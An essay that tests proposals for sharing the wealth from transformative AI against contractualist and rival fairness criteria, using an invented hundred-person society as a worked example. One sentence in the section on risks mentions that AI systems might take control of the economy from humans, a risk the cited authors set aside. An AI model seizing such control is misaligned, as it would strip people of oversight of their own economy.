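# Testing whether a plan for sharing the gains from transformative AI is fair to everyone

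## What is being shared and what a contractualist test asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This has not happened yet, but economists, governments and AI companies have already proposed plans for sharing the wealth if it does. Contractualism, a family of views in moral and political philosophy, holds that such a plan is acceptable only if its supporters could justify it to each person who would live under it, including whoever does worst from it.

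In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects and intended the term to cover more than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Economists often use the term more narrowly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses it to mean AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people can. Under the broad definition, most people might still have well-paid work, but under the narrow one, production no longer requires anyone's labour.

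### Why the gains could go to a few owners

People receive income either as pay for work or as a return on things they own. In rich countries, the return on capital (machines, buildings, equipment) has historically made up between 20 and 40 percent of national income. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why the share has stayed in that range by comparing capital to hammers and workers to hands. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. Likewise, when owners add more capital, each piece of it earns less, and workers earn more because they are now the scarce input. This would stop happening if machines could also do the work of the hands. New robots would stay useful however many there were, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100 percent.

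Growiec and colleagues reach a similar result with a small model. Output $Y$ requires physical capital $K$, which includes computer chips and robots, and cognitive work $S$, which people ($H$) and AI both supply:

$$Y = F(K, S), \qquad S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the weight of human work and $\omega$ sets how easily AI can replace it. If $\omega$ is negative, AI is a tool, human work stays essential, and labour keeps a stable share of income in the long run. If $\omega$ is positive (up to 1), human work is no longer essential and labour's share goes to zero. The share paid for AI software also goes to zero, because software can spread to whatever hardware exists. Hardware then becomes the bottleneck, and nearly all the income goes to its owners. So the companies that make the models might earn enormous sums during the transition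 and later lose income share to whoever owns the chips, data centres and robots. The result depends on AI covering *all* the essential tasks. If it covers only most of them, people move into the rest, their work becomes the bottleneck, and labour's share recovers.

Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put US income before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and publicly traded shares at well over 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans had no shares at all. Shares in AI start-ups are even harder to buy, since usually only founders, early employees and large investors can buy into a private company directly. In *The Windfall Clause*, O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) add reasons to expect concentration that are specific to the AI industry. Serving one more customer costs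 an AI firm little, which favours the largest seller. And if a system can apply what it learns in one field to another, a firm with data from many fields has an advantage over a specialist. They admit that this second effect may be weak, in which case AI might produce separate monopolies in many industries rather than a few giant firms.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would lower labour's share of income but still raise the average wage, although wages in some sectors could drop. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model which workers would gain and which would lose. In their model, workers whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff and routine coders, have to compete with AI on price, so their pay falls in absolute terms as AI improves, even while total output grows. Pay for the engineers who build AI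 rises faster than output, and pay for doctors and teachers roughly keeps pace with it. Forecasts for more powerful AI vary far more. The models that *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews include ones in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse, depending on the assumptions.

US statistics from late 2026 are consistent with a shift towards owners, but they don't show that AI caused it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour rose 2.4%, while hourly pay after inflation rose 0.7%. Employment did not collapse, as hours worked grew by 0.2%. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces the decline back to the end of 1960, when the share was 66.2%.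 *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economist Gregory Daco's view that the recent productivity gains predate AI. The main reasons to expect concentrated gains are therefore the models and the pattern of ownership.

### What makes these gains a hard case

One difficulty is the size of the gains. Many disputes about distribution involve scarcity, where helping one group takes something another group needs. Here the surplus might be large enough that nobody has to lose. In Jackson and Kanik's model, taxes on the workers who gain can leave every type of worker better off than before AI. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a single firm with profits of at least 1% of world output, which is now more than a trillion dollars a year. At that scale, a government that left displaced workers in poverty could hardly claim that it lacked the money to help them.

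Many people and institutions also contributed to the gains. Language models learn from text, code and images that millions of people made, mostly for other purposes and without payment from the firms that train on them. Universities did much of the early research on neural networks, often with public money. Owners can reply that they risked losing all the capital they put up, that every inventor builds on public knowledge, and that their rivals could read the same papers. The size of any one contributor's claim is also hard to measure, because removing one person's writing from the training data would hardly change a model, while removing everyone's would leave nothing to train on.

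Transformative AI also brings risks, many of which fall on people with no stake in the AI firms. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that AI could make workers unemployable through no fault of their own, even if they are willing to work or retrain. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones partly by bringing modern equipment to underused labour, and Trammell and Patel expect that process to slow or stop once capital can replace labour. The people who would lose from this have no vote in the countries where the AI firms pay tax. Finally, AI systems might take control of the economy from humans. Growiec and colleagues regard this as a risk to humanity's existence, but they assume in their analysis of redistribution that people avoid it. That assumption is reasonable for studying taxes, but it leaves out part of what a bystander might object to. A sharing plan can compensate people for a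 risk only if things go well enough for there to be gains.

### Three kinds of plan

A guaranteed minimum income sets a floor on everyone's income but doesn't limit inequality above it. Full equality gives every person an equal share of the gains or, in its most demanding version, of total income. A windfall clause is a firm's binding promise, made in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI.

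A floor and an equal share can look similar at first but later diverge. Jackson and Kanik calculate the tax on AI-building workers that each aim would require. Keeping displaced workers at their old level of consumption requires a tax rate that rises and later falls, because growth makes a fixed target cheaper to meet. Giving all workers an equal share of the growth requires a rate that keeps rising.

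Plans that pay out the same amount can also differ in who controls the source of the money. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much of this control ordinary people get. Philanthropy gives them the least. Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives them a little through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf, and universal basic capital makes each citizen a shareholder directly. An equity fund of either sort could pay for a floor or for equal shares, so it is better seen as a way to carry out a plan than as a fourth aim.

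### Justifying a plan to each person

The best-known contractualist is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose *What We Owe to Each Other* appeared in 1998. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, his theory compares objections one person at a time. Suppose a principle imposes a burden on Ann. That alone does not entitle her to reject it. She has to look at the alternatives, and if each of them would impose a heavier burden on somebody else, a reasonable Ann withdraws her objection. If some alternative would burden nobody as heavily, her objection stands. Nobody may add together many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's large complaint. (Scanlon, John Rawls and Thomas Nagel word their tests differently, and the wording can change the verdict.)

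The main rival to contractualism is utilitarianism, which judges a plan by the total welfare it produces. The two can disagree, as in an invented village of ten people who each have an income of $40,000 before AI arrives. Under plan A, seven people rise to $100,000 and three translators, who lose their trade, fall to $5,000. Under plan B, a tax holds the seven at $75,000 and brings the translators up to $45,000. Plan A produces the larger total, $715,000 against $660,000. But a translator under plan A can complain of being destitute and $40,000 worse off than under plan B. The strongest complaint against plan B comes from someone who has $75,000 instead of $100,000. Compared one by one, the translator's complaint is clearly stronger, so plan A fails the contractualist test.

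A utilitarian would rightly object that the example adds up dollars, when a dollar means more to a poor person. Correcting for this changes the result. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of welfare. Moving from plan B to plan A then raises each winner's welfare by 0.29 units and lowers each translator's by 2.20. With seven winners, the translators' losses are larger in total, and the utilitarian also picks plan B. With 23 or more winners and the same three translators, the sum again favours plan A. The contractualist still picks plan B, since no single winner's complaint has grown. AI could easily ruin a few million people while billions gain modestly, so this disagreement matters in practice.

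Critics think contractualism is wrong to ignore how many people bear a loss. If sparing one person a loss meant imposing a very slightly smaller loss on each of a million others, most people would want the million to count for something. Whether contractualism can do without adding up people's losses is one of the standing challenges listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and it is more likely to arise for a plan that affects whole populations than for a promise between friends. The objection is much weaker in the village example, where the translators' loss is ruinous and larger than anyone else's.

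Contractualism also allows complaints unrelated to the size of someone's income. In the encyclopedia's example, a person can reject a rule that assigns burdens by race, even if a random rule would impose the same burden on them, because the racial rule fails to respect their standing as a person. Similar reasoning might apply to the control of capital. A worker could find a monthly payment large enough and still object that it lasts only as long as the owners of the machines, or a government that no longer needs workers, choose to keep paying. Trammell and Ho discuss a practical version of this worry, which is that people whose labour is worth little can no longer strike. They also point out that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, so the payments would not have to be fragile.

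### Fairness, votes and signatures

Whether a plan is fair is a separate question from whether people would vote for it. If everyone in the village votes for the plan that gives them the higher income, plan A wins seven to three, but the translators' complaint is just as strong afterward. A fair plan can also lose an election. An election within one country leaves out foreigners whose prospects the plan affects, and a contractualist must be able to justify the plan to them too.

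Whether developers would sign is a third question, and it is mostly about bargaining. Contractarianism, a tradition in ethics running from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier, treats morality as a deal between self-interested parties. A firm that can walk away gets better terms in such a deal. Contractualism, despite the similar name, does not treat the ability to walk away as grounds for objecting to a plan. That ability can still limit how much a government collects, since, as Growiec and colleagues warn, owners may move their capital abroad if countries fail to coordinate.

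A company's signature doesn't show that a plan is fair either. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a windfall clause costs a firm little in expectation, because the firm pays only in the unlikely event that it earns enormous profits, and that signing could improve its relations with employees and governments. A company might sign for those reasons alone, even if some displaced worker could reasonably reject the terms. It might also have a good reason to refuse, because the plan must be justifiable to its founders and investors too. A contractualist has to weigh the burden the plan would place on each of them against the burden someone else would bear without it.

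## Choosing which test to apply

Philosophers disagree about how to do that weighing. Four procedures are specific enough to apply to a plan for sharing AI wealth: Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection, Nagel's unanimity test, Rawls's choice from behind a veil of ignorance, and bargaining from a no-deal point. They can produce different results for the same plan. Much of the difference comes from two easily overlooked choices, how to measure a complaint and whom to count as a party.

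### Scanlon: comparing complaints in pairs

Scanlon's test compares complaints one person at a time, as in the village example, which philosophers call pairwise comparison. To apply it to several plans, we find the strongest complaint that any one person, such as a displaced translator, a doctor or a founder, could make against each plan. A plan fails if the strongest complaint against some alternative is weaker than the strongest complaint against it.

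Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. His test doesn't require anyone to agree to anything. It depends on the reasons people have for rejecting a principle, and counts only those that come from how their own lives would go under it. For example, an owner can't reject a tax just by saying that people have a right to what they own, since the test is supposed to explain which rights people have. The owner has to say what would be bad about living under the tax.

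The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the test is too demanding. In one case, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Most people think that Grey may refuse, but White's complaint against a principle that allows refusal seems stronger than Grey's complaint against one that forbids it. Scanlon replies that Parfit has compared only the effects of a single transfer, not those of living under the principle in general. If organs always went to whoever would gain most from them, White could not count on keeping the new one either. Everyone has reason to want the security of knowing what they can keep, and Scanlon thinks this is enough to protect Grey, though he admits that others may dispute it.

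An AI owner could make a similar argument, but it would protect them less. Security is a good reason to object to sudden confiscation, but a much weaker reason to object to a high tax rate that the government announced years ahead, because the owner can plan for it and will still be rich. Workers want security too, and they don't have it if their income depends on an owner's generosity each year.

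Because the test is comparative, it normally leaves some plan standing. Let $C_i(p)$ be the strength of person $i$'s complaint against plan $p$, taking as the point of comparison whichever alternative would be best for $i$. The surviving plan is the one with the smallest value of

$$\max_i \, C_i(p)$$

and any finite list of numbers has a smallest member. Nagel, in *The Justification of Equality*, a lecture from 1977, described such an option as the "least unacceptable" one, because every other option is more unacceptable to someone than this one is to anyone. People may still lose a great deal under it.

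There are exceptions. Scanlon accepts that some questions about the strength of reasons may have no determinate answer, in which case the complaints don't all fit on one scale. Comparing plans two at a time can also go in a circle. Suppose three people would have 0, 1 and 2 units of welfare under plan A, 1, 2 and 0 under plan B, and 2, 0 and 1 under plan C. In each pair, one plan costs somebody 2 units and the other costs nobody more than 1, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. (With the formula above, the three plans tie.)

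Ties are also a problem. Adams (2001) objects that if two complete sets of moral principles are both reasonable, and adopting one means rejecting the other, then it seems that someone could reasonably reject any given set. Scanlon's account of conventions offers part of an answer. When people need a shared practice and several would do, it is wrong to violate the one that most people already accept, unless it is unfair or needlessly burdensome. When no practice exists yet, people have to help establish one. AI wealth is closer to the second case, so a developer could not excuse inaction by pointing out that several sharing plans are equally good.

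### Nagel: two standpoints in each person

In Nagel's theory, set out in *Equality and Partiality* (1991), a legitimate political system must satisfy two standpoints within each person who lives under it. As G. A. Cohen describes them in *Mind the gap*, things get their value from my own interests, relationships and commitments when I take the personal standpoint, while from the impersonal standpoint I realise that my life is no more important than anyone else's.

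Daniel Cohen (1993), in a review also titled *Equality and Partiality*, quotes the wording of the test. The use of state power must be "capable of being authorized by each citizen", and the system must rest on principles that "no one could reasonably reject", given the aim of finding a basis for general agreement. This is almost Scanlon's formula, and Nagel took it from an earlier paper by Scanlon. The two differ in what makes an objection reasonable. Under Nagel's criterion, a person can object that the system gives their interests too little weight, or that it demands too much of them for the sake of others. To run the test, one describes the whole system, which fails if anybody could make either objection.

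The test applies to the system's principles and institutions, so a citizen who loses a particular vote on tax rates can't use it to veto the result. Nagel also held that governments need as much justification for leaving incomes alone as for changing them. In his words, every arrangement has to be justified "by comparison with every other real possibility". A government that lets AI profits go entirely to the owners has therefore chosen a plan, and must justify it just as it would a heavy tax.

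Nagel's test may reject every plan because it sets a minimum that a poor person must receive and a maximum that a rich person can be required to give up, and neither limit is relaxed to accommodate the other. Nothing guarantees that any feasible plan satisfies both. Under Scanlon's test, an owner's complaint fails if every alternative would be worse for somebody else, but under Nagel's, an owner might accept that the workers' need is greater and still reasonably say that the sacrifice is too much. As *Partial Equality* (1998) notes, *Equality and Partiality* allows that the rich and the poor could both reasonably refuse each other's terms, which would result in a deadlock.

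The two limits have no agreed values, which makes them hard to apply in practice. Daniel Cohen remarks that in Anglo-American law, twelve jurors on a particular day usually decide what the "reasonable" person believes. *Partial Equality* adds that Nagel did not name a measure of well-being. He also did not give the worst off absolute priority. He thought that a large enough benefit to enough better-off people could outweigh their claims, so his view gives some weight to the number of people who benefit, which Scanlon's excludes.

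### Rawls and Harsanyi: choosing without knowing who you are

In the test John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), self-interested people choose the basic rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their class, talents or tastes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their ignorance makes them take everyone into account, whereas Scanlon's people know who they are and want to justify themselves to others. Rawls also denied them any probabilities, so they can't assume that they have an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that they would therefore guard against the worst outcome and, once everyone's basic liberties and opportunities were secure, adopt the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. In practice, one finds the worst-off group under each plan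 and picks the plan whose worst-off group has the most.

*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) illustrates the difference principle with taxes. If taxes are so high that everyone ends up with the same income, few people have an incentive to learn skills or work hard, so everyone is fairly poor. Cutting taxes from that level makes everyone richer at first. The difference principle requires the tax rate at which the income of the worst off is highest, since any further cut would help the better off at their expense.

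The economist John Harsanyi put people behind the same kind of veil and reached a different conclusion. If I have one chance in $n$ of being each of the $n$ members of a society, my expected welfare is the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(y_i)$$

where $u(y_i)$ is the welfare that person $i$ gets from income $y_i$. A rational and self-interested chooser would maximise this average, even if some people ended up lower than they had to. Otsuka thinks that Rawls had no good ground for refusing equal chances. He concludes that choosers behind the veil would prefer the highest average income, with a floor to prevent disaster, over the difference principle.

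Otsuka takes this as a reason to distrust the veil rather than to adopt the average, and he argues from a case of Nagel's. A parent of two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability, has to choose between moving to a city with good medical care and a suburb that the healthy child would love. In Otsuka's version, the healthy child's welfare would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's would be 10 and 6. For a single child with an even chance of turning out healthy or disabled, expected welfare is higher in the suburb, at 15.5 against 15. But with two actual children, moving to the suburb gives one the whole gain and the other the whole loss. The disabled child could complain of being worse off than their sibling and also worse off than they would have been in the city. Otsuka thinks this complaint justifies choosing the city, and that the veil hides it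 by treating two people as two possible fates of one person.

The healthy child loses 5 by moving to the city, and the disabled child loses only 4 by moving to the suburb, so a pairwise test favours the city only if it gives extra weight to the worse-off child's loss. Nagel agreed that helping the disabled child was more urgent, and he thought that adding a third, healthy child would not make it less so. But he rejected absolute priority for the worse off, because a large improvement for someone slightly better off can matter more than a tiny one for someone worse off.

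In another of Otsuka's examples, a hundred people stand on the hundred steps of an escalator, one on each step, and each person's height represents their welfare. In a second arrangement, the person from the bottom step stands at the top and everyone else is one step lower. The average and lowest heights are the same in both, so neither Harsanyi's theory nor Rawls's gives any reason to prefer one arrangement. But neither theory takes into account that the person at the bottom in the first arrangement is 99 steps lower than they would be in the second, while nobody in the second is more than one step lower than they would be in the first. A test that compares individual complaints therefore favours the second.

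The same issue could arise if AI changes *who* is worst off. Otsuka imagines a choice between an economy that rewards mathematics and one that rewards manual skill, where people with mathematical talent and people with manual talent would swap places. Rawls's principle ranks the two economies as equal, as long as the worst off get the same amount in each. Particular people could still ask why they must be the ones at the bottom. For example, AI may push routine coders below electricians they used to out-earn.

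### Nash and Gauthier: bargaining from a no-deal point

A bargaining test starts with what each party would have if there were no agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed selecting the outcome with the largest product of gains,

$$\prod_i \left(u_i - d_i\right)$$

where $u_i$ is party $i$'s welfare under the deal and $d_i$ is their welfare without one. Nobody signs a deal that leaves them below $d_i$. Because the gains are multiplied, an outcome scores badly if any party gains almost nothing.

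Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), used a different rule. Take the most that a party could get from any deal the others would still sign. Their relative concession is the part of that possible gain that they give up:

$$\frac{u_i^{\max} - u_i}{u_i^{\max} - d_i}$$

The parties should settle on the outcome where the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

Both rules assume that the parties care about their own aims and that the no-deal point is an acceptable place to start. Scanlon objects to the first assumption. In theories like Gauthier's, other people's reasons affect what can be justified to me only if I happen to care about those people or their actions affect me. One person who thinks the poor don't deserve help could then block any duty to help them. Rawls objects to the second assumption because an outcome that reflects how well each party could threaten the others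 also reflects whatever injustice gave them that power. A defender of bargaining can say that it at least gives selfish people a reason to comply. *Partial Equality* points out that on such theories, people in abject poverty have every reason to use disruptive and violent tactics, so even rich people who care only about their privileges stand to gain by sharing.

### A society of a hundred people

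The following society and all the applications of the tests to it are invented. It has 80 workers, 19 affluent people and one owner of the AI industry. The table gives each person's yearly income, in thousands of dollars, under six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Each worker (80) | Each affluent person (19) | Owner (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 200 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Unshared AI | 20 | 600 | 67,000 | 80,000 |
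| Minimum income | 60 | 600 | 63,800 | 80,000 |
| Windfall clause | about 407 | 600 | 36,053 | 80,000 |
| Difference principle | 550 | 700 | 12,700 | 70,000 |
| Full equality | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |

In the example, AI multiplies total income by ten but halves the workers' pay if the gains aren't shared. The minimum income costs the owner $3.2 million and raises every worker's income from $20,000 to $60,000. Under the windfall clause, the owner gives away about 46% of their income, which the workers divide equally. Neither plan reduces output. The difference principle and full equality do, because they tax heavily enough to weaken incentives, though the size of the reduction is an assumption, not an estimate. Full equality reduces output so much that everyone, including the workers, would have more under the difference principle. A supporter of full equality could still defend it on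 grounds other than income, such as equal standing.

A pairwise comparison needs a measure of complaints. Suppose first that welfare is again the logarithm of income, so that someone who gets $a$ when they could have had $b$ has a complaint of $\ln(b/a)$. If we compare the minimum income with the difference principle, a worker's complaint against the minimum income is $\ln(550/60) = 2.22$, and the owner's complaint against the difference principle is $\ln(63{,}800/12{,}700) = 1.61$. The worker has the stronger complaint, so the minimum income fails.

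The windfall clause does better. A worker's complaint against it is 0.30, because they would get $407,000 instead of the $550,000 they could have had. The owner's complaint against the difference principle is now 1.04, so the windfall clause wins this comparison. It also wins when people may compare each plan with all the others. The strongest complaint against it is then 0.62, from the owner, who would have most with unshared AI. The strongest complaint is 1.66 against the difference principle, 2.22 against the minimum income, 3.31 against unshared AI, 4.20 against having no AI and 4.90 against full equality.

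Rawls's test gives a different result. It favors the difference principle, because no one has less than the workers under any arrangement, and the workers have more under the difference principle than under the others. Harsanyi's average also favors it if welfare is logarithmic in income. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the hundred people would value the difference principle as highly as receiving about $594,000 for certain. The figure is $500,000 for full equality, $458,000 for the windfall clause and $100,000 for the minimum income.

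Rawls and Harsanyi would disagree about a slightly different plan. Suppose the government could divide the $70 million produced under the difference principle so that each worker gets $540,000, each affluent person gets $1 million and the owner gets $7.8 million. Harsanyi would favor the change because average welfare would rise, as the gain to the affluent outweighs everyone else's losses. Rawls would reject it because it takes $10,000 from each of the worst off.

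Nagel's test needs limits on what each person can reasonably refuse, and whoever applies it has to invent these too. If a worker can reasonably refuse anything under $500,000 when so much is available, and the owner can reasonably refuse to give up more than half of $67 million, then every arrangement fails. The workers can reject the windfall clause and everything that pays them less, and the owner can reject the difference principle and full equality. If the workers' limit were $400,000, the windfall clause would pass.

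### How the measure of complaints changes the verdict

Logarithmic welfare is a convenient assumption, but the result depends heavily on it. Economists often use a more general formula,

$$u(y) = \frac{y^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

which becomes the logarithm when $\eta = 1$. The number $\eta$ sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If $\eta$ is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If it is 1, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, and if it is 2, a hundred times as much. Comparing the six arrangements two at a time, by the size of the largest individual loss, gives these winners:

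| Value of $\eta$ | Arrangement that beats all the others |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.6 | Unshared AI |
| About 0.6 to 0.8 | Minimum income |
| About 0.8 to 1.3 | Windfall clause |
| Above about 1.3 | Difference principle |

So someone could defend almost any of these plans by calling the test contractualist and picking a suitable $\eta$. Low values are hard to believe, however. At $\eta = 0.5$, an extra dollar would matter only about 58 times as much to a worker living on $20,000 as to an owner with $67 million. The serious dispute is between the windfall clause and the difference principle.

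The logarithm also seems to give too much weight to the owner's complaint. Suppose the only choices are unshared AI and no AI. A worker whose pay would fall from $40,000 to $20,000 with unshared AI has a complaint of 0.69. An owner who would stay at $1 million without AI instead of rising to $67 million has a complaint of 4.20. Judged by size of loss, the owner's complaint is six times as strong, so society should introduce AI and share nothing. Few contractualists would accept this. Scanlon is inclined to agree with Parfit that the strength of a person's reason can depend on how badly off they would be without the benefit, as well as on the size of the benefit. Measuring complaints with a welfare formula leaves this out, unless the value the formula gives to extra income falls steeply enough as income rises to make up for it.

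Otsuka defends the difference principle by considering how well off the person complaining already is. He asks how anyone could justify making the better-off group richer still at the expense of people who have less than that group already had. In the example, the owner has $12.7 million under the difference principle. Moving to the windfall clause would give the owner another $23 million and take $143,000 from each worker. On this reasoning, the owner has no good complaint against the difference principle, regardless of the logarithmic calculation, so the difference principle should be chosen.

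The case for the windfall clause is that the workers wouldn't be badly off under it. They would have ten times what they had before AI, so their claim to another $143,000 is not as urgent as a claim to food or medicine would be. Nagel allowed large gains for better-off people to take priority over very small gains for worse-off people. But a 35% higher income is not a very small gain, and it's hard to see what urgent need the owner could meet with $36 million. The difference principle therefore seems to have the stronger case if complaints depend on need. The minimum income does much worse, since the workers' loss is larger and leaves them far poorer.

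The measure could also rest on something other than income or preference. Nagel's lecture cites Scanlon's example of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. However strongly he wants the monument, he doesn't have as strong a claim to other people's help with it as he would to their help with food. By the same standard, an owner who cares passionately about remaining the richest person in the country has only a weak complaint.

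### How the count of parties changes the verdict

Bargaining also requires choosing a no-deal point, which is what happens if the parties don't agree. If that point is unshared AI, the owner would lose from any deal, so no bargain is possible. If it is no AI, and welfare is still logarithmic, workers would refuse unshared AI and the owner would refuse full equality, because each would end up below their no-deal income. That leaves the minimum income, the windfall clause and the difference principle as plans both could accept.

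If each of the three groups sends one representative, the product of gains is 9.14 for the windfall clause, 8.35 for the difference principle and 1.85 for the minimum income, so Nash's rule selects the windfall clause. If all hundred people bargain for themselves, the workers' gain enters the product 80 times and the owner's only once. The product for the difference principle is then more than 100,000 times the product for the windfall clause, even though nobody's income or welfare under either plan has changed.

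Harsanyi's average is just as sensitive to whether people or groups are counted. A chooser with an equal chance of being any *person* prefers the difference principle, but one with an equal chance of belonging to any of the three *groups* prefers the windfall clause, because the chance of being the owner rises from 1% to 33%. Gauthier's rule doesn't have this problem. The owner makes the largest relative concession under both plans, about 14% under the windfall clause and 39% under the difference principle, and these figures stay the same however many workers take part in the bargaining. The results of Scanlon's and Rawls's tests don't change either.

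A test with three representatives may accurately model a negotiation between an AI company, a trade union and a professional association, so it may help predict what the company would sign. But it is a poor test of fairness, because it gives one owner's interests as much influence as those of eighty workers. Counting all hundred people corrects this, but it makes the outcome depend on how many people are on each side, which Scanlon's test was meant to avoid. Pairwise comparison is a better way to check whether a plan is fair to each person, provided that its users say how they measured the complaints and give extra weight to those of the worse off.

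## Fixing the baseline, the parties and the risks

Anyone who applies pairwise comparison must still decide what each person could have had instead, whose complaints count, and how to treat a harm that may never happen.

### What people could have had instead

In the hundred-person example, one natural baseline is a world without AI, where each worker earns $40,000 and the owner earns $1 million. The owner would rather measure from a world where AI's gains aren't shared, since that is what they would have if nobody taxed them. A worker might argue that AI grew out of a common resource, the writing and research of millions of people, so everyone has an equal claim to the income it adds. AI adds $72 million in total, or $720,000 per person. Adding that share to each person's no-AI income gives a baseline of $760,000 for a worker and $1.72 million for the owner.

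The table shows how far each plan moves a worker and the owner from each baseline, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Plan | From no AI (worker / owner) | From unshared AI (worker / owner) | From an equal claim (worker / owner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum income | +20 / +62,800 | +40 / −3,200 | −700 / +62,080 |
| Windfall clause | +367 / +35,053 | +387 / −30,947 | −353 / +34,333 |
| Difference principle | +510 / +11,700 | +530 / −54,300 | −210 / +10,980 |
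| Full equality | +460 / −500 | +480 / −66,500 | −260 / −1,220 |

Full equality is the only plan that leaves anybody worse off than they would be without AI, because it halves the owner's income. If the baseline is instead a world with AI whose gains aren't shared, even the minimum income counts as a loss to the owner. The $20,000 that each worker lost when AI arrived isn't counted, because it is already part of that baseline.

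The no-AI baseline is uncertain, because wages would probably have grown without AI too. At 2% a year, a $40,000 wage becomes $59,400 after twenty years, so a $60,000 minimum income would then be worth almost no more to a worker than the wage they would have had without AI. The owner's contribution is also smaller if a rival would have built the same system a year later, because the owner then only gave the world AI a year sooner.

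The equal claim has a different problem, because people will produce the $72 million only while they have a reason to. In the example, full equality cuts total income to $50 million. The gain is then $42 million, or $420,000 each, which lowers a worker's baseline to $460,000. Workers get more than that under both full equality and the difference principle.

Someone who thinks the owner only has to repair the damage would ask for much less. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes Robert Nozick's standard that a payment fully compensates a person if it leaves them no worse off than if the other party had never acted. Restoring $20,000 to each worker would cost the owner $1.6 million a year, or 2.4% of the owner's income, and the workers would be back at $40,000 in a society ten times as rich. The standard doesn't settle whether the owner owes even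 that, and many libertarians would say nobody owes compensation for outcompeting someone.

The choice of baseline matters less under Scanlon's test, which compares plans with one another. As Gilabert points out in *Contractualism and Poverty Relief* (2007), a principle doesn't have to benefit everyone, so the owner can't reject a plan just because it leaves them below some favoured starting point. The result depends more on which plans are compared. If the only options are unshared AI and a minimum income, no worker has a complaint against the minimum income, but every worker has a strong one once the difference principle is added as an option. Leaving out an option therefore has much the same effect as choosing a convenient baseline.

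### Whose complaints count

Nagel's test covers the people who live under a political system, while Scanlon's covers anyone whom a principle affects. Suppose the hundred people in the example live in a world of 2,500, making them 4% of the population, roughly the American share of the real world's. Dividing the $72 million gain equally among the hundred gives each $720,000. If all 2,500 people have a claim, each gets $28,800. For someone living on $2 a day, that is still nearly forty times their present income.

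Gilabert's case for helping people abroad begins with Scanlon's principle that it is wrong not to relieve someone's dire plight if you can do so with a slight or moderate sacrifice. Gilabert's example is Malawi in the mid-2000s, where about 900,000 people had HIV and treatment cost a dollar a day, twice the typical income. The programme that supplied the drugs reached about 400 people. A patient has a much stronger reason to reject a rule that makes help optional than a rich person has to reject a rule that requires a modest sacrifice.

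But most rich people don't follow such a rule. Suppose two donors should each pay $365 to treat a different patient, and one refuses. The other has to pay double or let a patient die. Gilabert thinks the patient's claim takes priority, but that the willing donor still has a fair complaint about doing someone else's share. A compulsory scheme, such as a tax, would address both. Gilabert concludes that rich people have a duty of justice to support such a scheme, and to help create one if none exists. An AI developer that promised to share its profits abroad while its rivals promised nothing would be in the willing donor's position.

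Libertarians object that people owe help only for poverty they caused. Gilabert answers that rich countries caused some of it, for example by letting corrupt rulers borrow money and sell natural resources in their people's name. More importantly, Gilabert denies that the duty to help depends on who caused the poverty, because an interest in avoiding tax is much weaker than an interest in staying alive.

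This argument supports a floor for everyone in the world, but not equal shares. It concerns necessities such as food, health care, housing and education, so a foreigner who already lives decently would get nothing from it. It also depends on the cost being modest. Gilabert cites an estimate by the philosopher Thomas Pogge that ending severe poverty would take about 1.2% of the income of the world's rich. A more generous floor would cost far more. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) calculates that world output would have to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 level before 5% of it could give everyone $40,000 a year. If output rose only tenfold, as total income does in the hundred-person example, the same payment would take 24 to 38% of output.

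People not yet born have no votes or shares, and some contractualists would give them only weak claims. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* measures the strength of a claim by how much an action improves one person's prospects. Any particular future person is very unlikely to exist, so nothing done today improves their prospects much. Rethink Priorities concludes that a contractualist should pay for malaria nets before trying to prevent human extinction.

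That reasoning is less convincing for a sharing plan. Scanlon's test considers the reasons anyone in a given position would have, and someone will certainly be born without capital into an economy that no longer needs their labour. That person could object to a plan that spends the whole gain on people now alive. A difficulty remains, because different plans would lead to different people being born. Someone born poor under one plan might never have existed under another, so they can't say the first plan made them worse off. A contractualist who wants to protect future people has to allow complaints that belong to a position rather than to an identifiable person.

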